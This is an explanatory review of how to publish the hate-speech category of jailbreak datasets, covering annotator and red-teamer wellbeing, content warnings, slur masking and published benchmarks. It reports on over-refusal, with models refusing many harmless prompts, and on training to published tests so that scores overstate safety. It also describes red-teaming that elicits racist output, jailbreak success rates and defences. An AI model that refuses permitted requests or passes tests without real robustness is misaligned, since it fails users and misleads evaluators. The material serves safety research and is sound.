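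Moderators' daily hours of exposure to distressing material did not predict their symptoms in either sample. Exposure may still be harmful. Most participants spent about four hours or less a day on such material, so there was little variation to analyse, and earlier surveys of moderators found more distress with more exposure. Frequent negative thoughts, ongoing stress and avoidant ways of coping were better predictors. A poorer workplace culture was associated with more severe depression. Participants were assessed only after they had started moderating, so the study can't establish that the job caused the symptoms.

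Annotating a jailbreak dataset is usually a lighter task than content moderation. About 90% of the international moderators had reviewed pornographic or explicit content, and about two-thirds had reviewed content involving terrorism or child abuse. If the six SORRY-Bench annotators shared the harmful responses equally, each read about 350, on many subjects, while a moderator may review hundreds or thousands of items in a day. The moderator studies show which harms to watch for, but the illness rates they report should not be used to predict illness among people who label text for a few weeks.

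Some annotators do this work continually, often with little protection. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks through online platforms, are less likely than employed moderators to have a human resources department or mental health support. They also have little recourse if the work harms them.

### People who test AI systems

Testers who try to make a model misbehave, often called red-teamers, help produce harmful text as well as read it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this "interactional labour". A tester may adopt the views and coded language of a white supremacist, persuade the model to write racist material, document the result and start again. The paper cites interviews and press accounts in which testers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD. In one set of interviews,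 people who were better at the work felt worse about themselves.

The argument that taking part adds to the harm rests mostly on analogy. Soldiers who have killed show more PTSD symptoms than others, even after researchers account for exposure to violence. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people became stressed when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. They showed less stress, but still some, when they could not see or hear her and she communicated only by text. This experiment is much closer to testing a chatbot than combat is, but it measured short-term stress and does not show that typing hostile requests does lasting damage. Not all testers find the work distressing, and those in an early study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about it.

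*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the subject. It points out that testers may have to study hateful groups before imitating them, which adds exposure that counts of prompts or outputs do not include.

Interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) suggest that employers also distribute the burden unevenly. Testers said the psychological toll received little recognition, and some felt they were contributing to their colleagues' distress. One participant said managers had moved men off testing pornographic content and assigned women instead. The paper reports that marginalised workers are steered towards harmful material over time. Interviews can't show how common this practice is, but a team looking for volunteers to test racist prompts could easily repeat it.

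### Testers from the targeted group

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in South Korea to make chatbots express prejudice against their own group. All had experienced the stigma attached to universities outside Seoul. Participants worked for 45 minutes and completed psychological questionnaires immediately before and after. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

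The table gives the size of each significant change as Cohen's d, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Change after the task | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Increase | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Increase | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Increase | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their group | Decrease | 0.47 |
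| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

The decrease in group esteem barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), so it is less certain than the rise in distress. Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they could not tell how much of the change came from reading prejudice against one's own group rather than from the effort of the task or from harmful text in general. They did not follow up with participants to see how long the effects lasted.

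In the interviews, some participants said abuse from a model hurt because they knew that models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they took the output as evidence of what people privately thought. One said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me." This suggests that published outputs could affect targeted readers differently from a single troll's posts, although all the participants had elicited the text themselves.

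Participants also described benefits. Several took pride in a successful attack even when the result hurt them, and many came to see themselves as protecting their community. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. But the researchers had told participants to count discriminatory answers as successes, which encouraged them to treat painful results as achievements. The researchers also measured distress before and after, but not participants' sense of agency, which emerged from the interviews.

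The sample probably understates the task's risk to a wider group, because participants had volunteered after a warning and the team had excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested a higher risk. Even so, the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of their reactions. Prejudice about universities also differs from racial or religious hatred, which may carry a threat of violence.

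### Why annotators' beliefs change the labels

A team might respond to these risks by keeping members of targeted groups away from the material. This would spare them distress but could change the dataset, because what people consider hateful varies with who they are and what they believe.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and compared the ratings with the annotators' identities and attitudes. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Those who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful tended to rate the same posts as more racist (0.53).

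Annotators' race made less difference. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 from white annotators. This is a Cohen's d of 0.30, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15 if the groups had been the same size. Ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly by annotators' race.

In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, six per post. Racist beliefs again predicted lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts, but the associations were weaker. Sap and colleagues also found that more conservative annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A panel's mix of beliefs could therefore lead it to miss racism against Black people and also to flag the way some of them write.

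The first study's averages allow a rough estimate of the effect of exclusion. A panel of two Black and four white annotators would give an anti-Black post an average offensiveness rating of about 3.68. Replacing the two Black annotators with white ones would lower it to 3.59. That difference would rarely change the label of an obviously abusive post, but it could change the label of a post near the cut-off.

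The loss may be greater for subtle prejudice. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which testers from the stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Their own participants based prompts on discrimination they had encountered in job interviews and private tutoring, which outsiders might never have thought to test for. But the weak effect of race in the first study suggests that adding a few annotators from a targeted group doesn't guarantee good labels. A team also needs to know about its annotators' attitudes and keep individual ratings as well as the majority label.

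The best course is to invite members of targeted groups to take part, tell them what the work involves and let them refuse without penalty. One or two people should not have to read everything about their own group. Better sampling of annotators still can't settle who has the authority to define harm.

Annotators who become desensitised to hate speech during a long task may judge later texts more leniently than earlier ones. A team could check for this by repeating a few early items near the end. If the judgements do shift, limiting exposure might protect the quality of the data as well as the annotators.

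### Harassment of authors

Researchers can face abuse for publishing this work. Kirk and colleagues describe a paper on gender bias that prompted misogynistic attacks on its lead author on Twitter. After another paper, on online misogyny, people abused the authors by name, published their personal information, complained to their funders and filed freedom of information requests to waste their time. Politicians attacked the authors and their institution, and national newspapers ran hostile opinion articles.

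These are individual cases and don't show how often such attacks happen. The attacks also followed the publication of papers on contested subjects, so a team that withholds its hate prompts but publishes its results may still become a target. Releasing the prompts adds the risk that readers will mistake a quoted hateful sentence for the researchers' own opinion.

Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to warn their institution before publication, remove private contact details from the web and decline interviews that are likely to go badly. A university press office can help a professor with this, but it may have no duty towards a freelance annotator named in the paper's acknowledgements. Teams should therefore ask annotators whether they want to be named.

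### Protective measures and the evidence for them

Kirk and colleagues recommend briefing annotators and researchers on the risks, checking in with them regularly, limiting their exposure, offering psychological support and debriefing them at the end. They also provide a checklist, HarmCheck, for documenting these steps. They suggest writing and debugging code with dummy text and using the real data only when a model requires it. This takes little effort and spares engineers from reading abuse unnecessarily.

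They offer these measures as guidance and do not test them, and evidence from elsewhere is indirect. The case for limiting exposure rests on the earlier moderator surveys that linked more exposure to more distress, but no study described here identifies a safe number of texts or hours. Gauthier and colleagues found more severe symptoms among international moderators who had talked to fewer people about their work. This suggests that strict confidentiality could be harmful, although people who are already unwell may also talk less.

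Pendse and colleagues report similar results from a survey of moderators. Moderators who talked to colleagues or had mental health services available were less distressed, but those who used the services were not. Distressed people are more likely to seek help, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared that their employer would find out or that the details would traumatise the counsellor. Paid peer support and a provider independent of the employer would address those fears.

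Pendse and colleagues borrow "de-roling" from the theatre, where actors use exercises to separate themselves from a character. A tester might use a different account or chat program for adversarial work and discuss afterwards how it felt to play the role. The idea fits the task well, but no trial has tested it with AI testers.

Kim and colleagues screened applicants, warned them twice, promised full pay to anyone who stopped early and had staff trained in counselling psychology watch for distress. Afterwards, they gave participants a breathing exercise, a debriefing and information about free counselling. Nobody reported sustained distress to the team, but participants completed the second questionnaire before the breathing exercise and debriefing, so their scores can't show whether either helped. The scores do show that distress rose sharply despite the screening, warnings and supervision.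 Kim and colleagues suggest also rewarding testers for recording a model's good answers, so that success does not always mean finding abuse.

### Whether machine-generated prompts reduce exposure

A team can have a language model write hate prompts, which spares people from inventing abuse or playing a racist. If interactional labour is as harmful as Pendse and colleagues argue, this is a real gain. But someone still has to check that the prompts make sense and that the outputs are labelled correctly. A model can also easily produce thousands of prompts, each of which may lead to several outputs that need checking.

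An automated judge can do much of that reading. If people checked a random tenth of 7,000 outputs, they would read 700. But teams often have good reason to send them the difficult cases instead, and in a hate category these may include subtle or unfamiliar forms of abuse. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes this pattern in annotation generally, with workers increasingly receiving complex and sensitive material as machines take over routine tasks. Pendse and colleagues expect the same in AI testing, where people may have to look for extreme content that automated methods miss.

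Automation can reduce how much harmful text people read overall, but it can also leave fewer people reading more distressing texts. A team that uses it should record how many harmful texts each person reads, as well as the total, and divide the difficult cases among its members. Automation changes little for targeted readers once the dataset is public.

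## Content warnings, masking and other ways to present hateful text

A team reporting on a hate category has to decide how much of the text to show and in what form. Kirk and colleagues think it is safest to quote no harmful examples, but they accept that a paper sometimes needs a few to explain a method or show how serious a problem is. Their HarmCheck checklist also covers how to present such examples.

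### HarmCheck item by item

HarmCheck has five items, and authors write a short statement on each. The risk of harm protocol records who might be hurt and what the team did to protect them. Besides targeted groups, annotators and readers, authors should think about bystanders. Kirk and colleagues apply the checklist to an earlier study of a dataset that paired images with racist and pornographic captions. The researchers in that study worked away from the lab so that nobody else would see their screens, and took turns with the worst material. Bystanders could also see the screens of a jailbreak team whose members read outputs at home or in an open-plan office.

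Authors describe their content warnings under "preview". A prominent warning should appear at least a page before the first example, with further warnings before specific sections, tables or figures. The first page should contain no harmful examples, so that readers can decide whether to continue. An author who wants to open with a picture of a successful attack should therefore take it from another category or use a harmless one. The image study put its blurred pictures in an appendix, after a blank page.

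"Distance" means separating the authors from the text they quote. They can use few examples, format them all the same way, and print them in grey or under a watermark. Distance is harder to create in a jailbreak dataset than in a collection of forum posts, because the researchers may have written the seed prompts themselves. They therefore need to explain that the prompts are tests and say whether a researcher, a model or a stranger online wrote each example.

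"Disclaim", which is optional, means stating where a text came from and correcting it. It matters most for false claims. If a model invented crime figures about a minority, the paper should name the model and the date, and give the correct figures next to the invented ones. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a false headline became more likely to accept its claim, even if they knew it was false.

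Authors explain under "respect" how they kept slurs to a minimum, removed personal details and avoided pejorative names for groups. In a jailbreak dataset, this also applies to category labels and file names, which people often copy without thinking. In another of the worked cases, a paper on hate expressed through emoji, the researchers replaced the first vowel of each slur with an asterisk. They could not do this with emoji because an asterisk would have hidden the whole character.

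Kirk and colleagues don't want authors to treat the checklist as a compliance form. They also wrote a fictional review in which the reviewer objects to violent quotations even though the paper under review includes a warning. The objection is reasonable, because a warning does not show that an example was necessary.

### What experiments say about content warnings

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 studies of people who did or did not receive a warning before seeing distressing material. The studies had more than 7,000 participants, according to the researchers' Heterodox Academy article, *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*. Of the 144 results, 142 came from samples that included trauma survivors.

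The number of studies in the table comes from *Caution*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science (APS). The effect sizes come from the 2022 preprint, as reported in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. Cohen's d is the difference between people with and without a warning, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect (d) | Confidence interval |
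|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Anxiety before seeing it | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The result for distress is the firmest, since the whole interval lies well below 0.2, which is conventionally a small effect. Warnings made people more anxious beforehand, but the interval for that effect runs from almost nothing to nearly large. Bridgland and colleagues describe the evidence on avoidance as mixed, with warnings either having no effect or, in some circumstances, increasing engagement with the material. In one study, people choosing between articles more often picked those with a warning, according to the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023).

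These findings apply only indirectly to a paper about jailbreaks. *Trigger warnings*, an article on The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, explains that they cover only warnings that the material might bring back memories or emotions from past experiences. General notices, such as film ratings, did not count. The usual sentence at the top of a machine learning paper, saying that it contains offensive text, is closer to a film rating. The article adds that the studies could not show whether warnings work differently for different cultural groups, which is a serious gap for anyone deciding how to warn readers about racist text.

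Later research gives little reason to expect warnings to keep people away. In a study described in Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary of the warnings they saw over seven days. Nearly 90% of those who saw one viewed the content anyway, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. The diaries can't show what participants would have done without a warning. By contrast, 48% of respondents in *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead others to avoid it.

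The wording of a warning may affect how people respond to the material. Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, describes an experiment in which 143 adults watched a 12-minute film with scenes of violence. One group received a detailed warning about the content and possible reactions, another a vague warning, and a third only an age restriction. Anxiety did not differ between the groups, but over the next three days, people who had received the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had received the detailed one. The group with only the age restriction did not have this increase.

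*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) recommends describing both the content and the likely reactions. The study's groups averaged fewer than 50 people each, and overall distress did not differ between them. The earlier studies that Bridgland and colleagues combined also found little difference between vague and specific warnings. In experiments with warning screens over images, detailed descriptions raised anxiety before viewing more than brief ones did. A short, specific warning ("Appendix B quotes two racist model outputs") is a reasonable compromise, though nobody appears to have tested one in a research paper.

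Advice on coping may help more than a warning alone. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* describes two studies of blurred images with a warning. Before showing participants any images in the first study, the researchers trained them to distract themselves or to think about an image differently. A research team could train its annotators this way, but training every reader of its paper would be impractical.

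### Warnings and the reader's choice

A common reply to these experiments is that warnings are meant to inform people, whether or not they reduce distress. BPS concludes that many readers will find warnings helpful in deciding what to look at, and that dropping them completely is unwarranted. This reply is sound, within limits. Similarly, a doctor who describes the risks of an operation respects the patient's choice, even if the patient becomes anxious and nearly all patients go ahead.

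The reply is weaker as a claim about how readers feel. In *Sending Signals*, Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed 738 American students videos of short lectures on psychological trauma. The lecturer began with a trigger warning, a statement that the classroom was a safe space, both or neither. Trigger warnings had no overall effect on how caring or trustworthy students found the lecturer. The safe space statement raised both ratings, though it also made the lecturer seem more left-wing and more supportive of censorship. In the film experiment, all three groups reported a high sense of respect, including the one that saw only an age restriction.

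The safe space statement included permission to disengage if the material became too distressing. Pratt and colleagues did not test that permission separately from the phrase "safe space", so it may not explain the result. If hateful examples are scattered through a paper's results, readers can avoid them only by giving up on the paper. Authors can make it easier to disengage by putting the examples in an appendix, telling readers that they can skip it, and writing the main text so that it makes sense without the examples.

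Reviewers at The Mental Elf, who study how young people discuss suicide online, worry that content warnings can become a formality and leave people less inclined to share sensitive material carefully. They argue that how people present distressing information matters more than whether they add a warning. For the hate speech category of a jailbreak dataset, that means deciding which words to print.

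### Masking, placeholders, paraphrase and visual marking

Suppose a team wants to report the seed prompt "Write a post that calls [GROUP] [INSULT]", where the dataset has a real group and a real insult in place of the brackets. The team can present the prompt in four main ways.

| Method | What the reader sees | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked letters | The full sentence, with an asterisk in the insult | The group, the structure and a recognisable word | The exact spelling |
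| Placeholders | The sentence as printed above | The structure and the type of attack | The group and the strength of the insult |
| Paraphrase | "A request for a post insulting an ethnic group" | The purpose | The wording and the structure |
| Visual marking | The full sentence in grey or under a watermark | Everything | Nothing, so the reader gets no protection from the words |

Masking a letter protects readers less than any other method except visual marking, because anyone who knows the word will fill in the gap. Readers can still see that the authors would rather not print the word. Kirk and colleagues favour placeholders, which convey the syntax and some of the meaning without repeating an attack on a particular group.

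Placeholders can hide a finding that depends on which group is targeted. If a model refuses to insult one religion but insults another, replacing both names with the same placeholder hides the paper's main result. Researchers can name the groups in a table of refusal rates and keep the placeholders for quotations. They also need to show severity, since a mild insult and a call for violence may look alike without their key words. A label such as "dehumanising comparison" gives readers most of the information they need.

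A team should mask insults, and mask a group's name only where the quotation attacks the group. It should not rely on a simple list of words. Kirk and colleagues warn that crude filters can erase the language of whole communities, for instance by removing "gay" from discussions of sexual health. Masking a group's name wherever it appears has a similar fault, because it treats the name as an obscenity.

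The case for masking the test file is much weaker. Masking a word usually changes its tokens, so the model may respond differently. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 hate prompts in their original wording but only 12 after masking. Another team runs the masked file on its own model, also gets 12, and compares that with the original 20. It would conclude that its model is safer, even though the two models may behave identically. Paraphrasing the file would be even worse, because attack prompts often work because of their wording.

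Masking also affects the people and programs that label outputs. An annotator who cannot see a masked word may not know whether it is a slur, a joke between friends or a harmless word. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that masking could constrain annotation in this way.

One solution is to show a masked sample in the paper and on the dataset's front page, and keep the exact wording in a separate file for testing. Another is to publish templates with placeholders, a list of group names and a short program that combines them on the user's computer. This keeps finished hateful sentences out of the public file while making the test repeatable. But someone misusing the program can insert any group they choose, and templates work badly for prejudice that is specific to one group, because a stereotype about one minority often makes no sense when applied to another.

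### Using and mentioning a slur

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that "Paris" has five letters mentions the name, because they are talking about the word and not the city. A racist who shouts a slur at a stranger uses it, while a researcher who prints it in quotation marks to report what a model wrote only mentions it.

If a slur offends because the speaker expresses contempt, mentioning it should be harmless, since the researcher expresses none. Masking the word would then be a courtesy at most. This view explains why dictionaries and court judgments can print slurs without insulting people.

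But it does not explain why many people avoid certain slurs even when they are discussing the word itself. The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs are prohibited words, which offend because someone has broken the prohibition, whatever the word means. A prohibition on a word can also cover quoting it, so quotation marks do not always help. Kirk and colleagues similarly print a certain anti-Black term with asterisks when they argue that white researchers should not decide whether it is offensive, although they are only mentioning the term.

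Defenders of the prohibition view also face a difficulty, because they must explain who sets the prohibition and why it is stricter for some slurs than for others. A more modest argument leads to much the same practical conclusion. If authors print a slur when a placeholder would have done, a reader from the targeted group may reasonably infer that they did not think about who would read it. On this argument, the offence comes from carelessness, so authors can answer it by giving a good reason for printing the word. They would have such a reason in an analysis of how a model handles different spellings of a slur, but not in a figure meant to catch the reader's eye.

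The distinction between using and mentioning hateful text also applies to the data file. Researchers who store a hateful output are mentioning it, while someone who copies the same sentence into a message to a member of the group it targets is using it. Readers can tell the two apart only by context, and a spreadsheet row has no quotation marks, grey type or explanation around it.

### Where the text appears without its warning

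Many people will see a dataset on a hosting site before they read the paper. Hugging Face shows rows from most public datasets in a table on the dataset's page, so if the file begins with hate prompts, a visitor may see them before reading the description. The owner can turn this viewer off, or add a tag marking the dataset as not suitable for every audience, which puts a notice about sensitive content in front of the page. Hosting sites change these features, so a team should check its page while logged out before announcing the release.

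A notice gives visitors a choice, but it probably won't make the text less upsetting. Across three studies in *A nervous wait*, Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister (2023) found that the blurred screens Instagram places over distressing images made people anxious beforehand and did not soften their reactions to the images. Switching off the dataset viewer protects visitors more, because they see the rows only if they choose to download them, but it also makes the dataset harder to inspect. A masked sample on the page would let visitors judge the format and quality, and gated access would limit who sees the rest.

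None of these settings carries over when someone copies the data. A mirror on another site may have no notice, a search engine may show a sentence as an excerpt, and a later collection may include the rows without the original description. The most durable warnings are inside the file, such as a column that labels each row as hate speech and another that records who or what wrote it. Most copies will keep these columns, but someone can still delete them or share a screenshot of a single row.

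Conference slides need stricter treatment than the paper. Readers can skip a page, but an audience sees a slide as soon as it appears, and anyone who wants to avoid it may have to walk out in front of colleagues. Photographs of slides also circulate without the speaker's explanation. Speakers rarely need the exact wording, so they can use placeholders throughout and refer anyone who wants the original text to the paper's appendix.

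## What publication contributes to safety evaluation

A team could avoid most of the trouble with masking and warnings by deleting its hate prompts once it had its results. The main reason to publish the exact wording instead is that other people can use it to test and repair models, though some of these uses require only a table of results, not the prompts themselves.

### How researchers use a published set

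The simplest use of a published jailbreak dataset is to compare models. A tester sends each model the same prompts under the same conditions, because a model's answers may change with its background instructions, length limit or randomness setting. The software that Chao and colleagues supply with JailbreakBench standardises the background instructions, switches off random variation and by default stops each answer at 150 tokens.

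The tester then scores all the outputs with one judge. In Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges, the best missed 5.5% of the responses that experts considered harmful, while Llama Guard missed 60.9%. Two teams that ran the same hate prompts on the same model could therefore report very different results if they used different judges.

A stored set of attack prompts also lets researchers compare defences. Chao and colleagues replayed attacks on Vicuna, an open model, with and without a defence called SmoothLLM, which tries several slightly altered copies of each prompt. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of one automated attack from 80% to 4%, but that of a well-known handwritten template only from 90% to 73%. Replaying old prompts gives a lower bound on the danger, because an attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it.

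Developers can also train a model to refuse published attack prompts, or use labelled examples to train a separate filter. They need harmless examples too. On JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, Vicuna refused 9% and Llama-2 refused more than 60%. A model that refused every question mentioning a minority would score very well in a benchmark's hate category, but members of that minority could not use it to ask about their own history.

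| Use | What the user needs | Do the exact prompts have to be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a new model | Prompts and judge | No, if whoever holds them runs the test |
| Checking a reported score | Prompts, outputs and labels | No, if outside reviewers get access |
| Comparing defences | Attack prompts | Usually, because many separate teams build defences |
| Training a filter | Many varied examples | Some do, but not those in the final test |
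| Choosing a model or setting policy | Results and their margin of error | No |

Researchers use jailbreak materials that others publish. Two months after JailbreakBench's preliminary release, Chao and colleagues listed papers, including Google's report on Gemini 1.5, that had already used its attack records, judge instructions or seed prompts.

Developers have relied less on public datasets. For the SafetyPrompts review, Röttger and colleagues examined the publications released with 29 leading models, as ranked in July 2024. Sixteen publications reported safety results, and 11 of those used undisclosed test data. Together, the 29 publications used only 14 open safety datasets. A team that publishes data for another category of hate speech therefore can't assume that developers will use it, although practice may have changed since 2024.

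### What tests of the hate category have found

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 24,000 English prompts, split equally between a practice set and an official set. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, while MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it to grade models. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, including hate. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so they should be equally difficult.

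In the hate category, a response fails if it demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics. Attacks on someone's profession, politics or criminal record do not count, and there are exceptions for fiction and education. The top grade requires a failure rate of no more than 0.1% on hate prompts. Half the prompts imitate users who ask plainly, half imitate users who know a little about safeguards, and none imitate expert attackers.

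Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of jailbreak attacks in a separate benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 24 seed prompts for each of 11 hazards, 264 in all. They sent each model the plain prompts and versions rewritten by known attacks. The results cover 11 attacks because the team excluded a twelfth that the judge could not handle.

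Their main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the percentage of responses that the judge classifies as acceptable. For hate, it was 82.29% for plain requests and 78.21% under attack, a gap of 4.08 percentage points. The table presents the same result as the percentage of unsafe responses, alongside some other hazards.

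| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The gap for hate was small because hate was one of the hazards where plain requests most often got an unsafe answer, which left the attacks fewer refusals to overcome. Plain requests got unsafe answers about four-fifths as often as attacks did. If that pattern holds more widely, a team could find much of a model's weakness on hate with seed prompts alone, which add far less risk than attack prompts when published. This wouldn't work for violent crime, where plain requests revealed almost none of the weakness.

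However, the hate figures come from a small sample. The 24 seed prompts and eight models produced 192 plain responses, so the 17.71% figure represents 34 responses. Even if the responses were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way, which is larger than the gap. Using the same seeds in both conditions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but 24 prompts can't represent all the ways people ask for hateful text. The team also deliberately chose prompts that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely but that most had handled well.

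The judge is another source of error. On 859 human-labelled responses, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Its error rates must have been different on the benchmark's own responses, because at these rates it would have flagged at least 37.9% of them even if all were safe, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. Researchers therefore can't use the measured rates to correct the published figures. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

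The averages also combine very different models. Across all hazards, unsafe responses rose under attack by an average of about 21 points in the three smaller models but fell in three of the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues don't know whether those three recognised the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten prompts or gave answers that the judge misclassified. They published hate results only as an average over all eight models, so the 4.08 points may combine a large rise in some with a fall in others.

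### How tests by group help the people attacked

Published tests can show which groups a system fails, which a single hate score cannot do. The clearest evidence for this comes from older work on hate speech detectors, the programs that platforms use to decide which posts to remove. A detector can fail a minority by missing abuse against its members or by removing their own posts.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built tests for both errors in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, most of whom had been targets themselves. Several complained that detectors removed posts that quoted hateful statements in order to condemn them, so the team wrote tests for such posts. *HateCheck* has 3,728 short texts in 29 tests and covers seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims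 and immigrants. Most texts came from templates, which gave the groups equal numbers of cases.

The team ran HateCheck on two research models and two commercial tools, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of texts each system labelled correctly in five of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | Research model 1 | Research model 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
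| Hate that uses a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Implied contempt | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

Perspective recognised most implied contempt but wrongly flagged about 84% of the posts that condemned hate by quoting it. SiftNinja made no mistakes on neutral mentions, but mainly because it flagged so little. It missed every example of implied contempt. An overall accuracy score would have hidden these differences. The research models also misclassified more content directed at some groups, such as women, than at others.

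Publishing the exact texts made these findings useful to others. From a score of 15.6% on one test, a developer can tell only that something is wrong with the detector. Reading the failed examples shows that the detector reacts to the quoted words regardless of the condemnation around them. The published file also labels each targeted text with the group it concerns, so developers can compare error rates between groups.

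*ToxiGen* (2022) addressed the tendency of toxicity detectors to flag harmless text because it mentions a minority group. The team used a language model to generate 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, so that a detector could not classify them correctly from the group's name alone. The toxic statements express prejudice indirectly. Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked as hate speech, and training an existing detector on the data made it significantly better at recognising machine-generated toxicity.

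Researchers still use ToxiGen. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) used its prompts to test whether DExperts, a method for steering models away from toxic text, also works on hate without slurs. The test needs the exact wording of the prompts because the model has to continue them. But the benefit came from publishing a very large collection of complete prejudiced statements, many of them polite enough to get past a simple word filter. A later team seeking similar benefits should first check whether ToxiGen already provides them.

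### Groups and languages with few tests

Researchers often use only part of what a public dataset covers. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), a study of hate speech detection, sampled 1,200 ToxiGen statements about six of the dataset's 13 groups: Black people, Mexicans, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and women. The sample omitted the other seven groups, including disabled people. A smaller sample takes fewer resources to run, but if several teams choose the same well-known groups, detectors may improve for those groups and not for others.

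The Jailbreak Benchmark also has too few hate prompts to compare groups reliably. If Maple and colleagues had divided their 24 hate prompts equally among the seven groups in HateCheck, each group would have had three or four.

Languages other than English have far less coverage. The SafetyPrompts review found just one dataset each devoted solely to Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. Translating English datasets can fill only part of this gap. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended HateCheck to ten languages, dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. All four systems had done badly on those tests in English. Speakers of the other languages may have their own forms of in-group speech that detectors wrongly flag, but a translated test won't reveal them.

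Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of AILuminate follows American English and cultural norms. For other languages, its main suppliers could use machine translation with human revision. For comparison, MLCommons asked Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, to write 1,000 Hindi hate prompts with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, is studying which African languages are ready for a benchmark. Models and automated judges often handle those languages poorly, so writing prompts in them is not enough.

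Publishing a new test adds more where tests are scarce. A hundred English prompts about a well-covered group add little to what developers already have, whereas a hundred good prompts in a language with no public test may reveal failures that nobody has measured. Those prompts may also be better material for misuse than anything else available in that language. Whether the language's speakers want such a collection made public is a separate question.

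### How openness can defeat its purpose

Contamination occurs when developers train a model on a test's questions, so the model's score no longer shows how it handles new ones. Developers may do this by accident, when the training text they collect from the web includes a public dataset, or deliberately, to raise the model's score.

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 published hate prompts but only 70 of 100 new prompts of the same kind and difficulty. The public test suggests a failure rate of 5%, but the rate for new requests is closer to 30%. The first figure would badly mislead someone choosing a model for a school. A contaminated test can therefore be worse than no test, because people may rely on it.

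One benefit Chao and colleagues expect from their attack records is that developers can train models on the published prompts. Training on 100 hate prompts may make a model safer in general, or may only teach it to recognise those 100. Developers can find out which only by testing the model on prompts it wasn't trained on.

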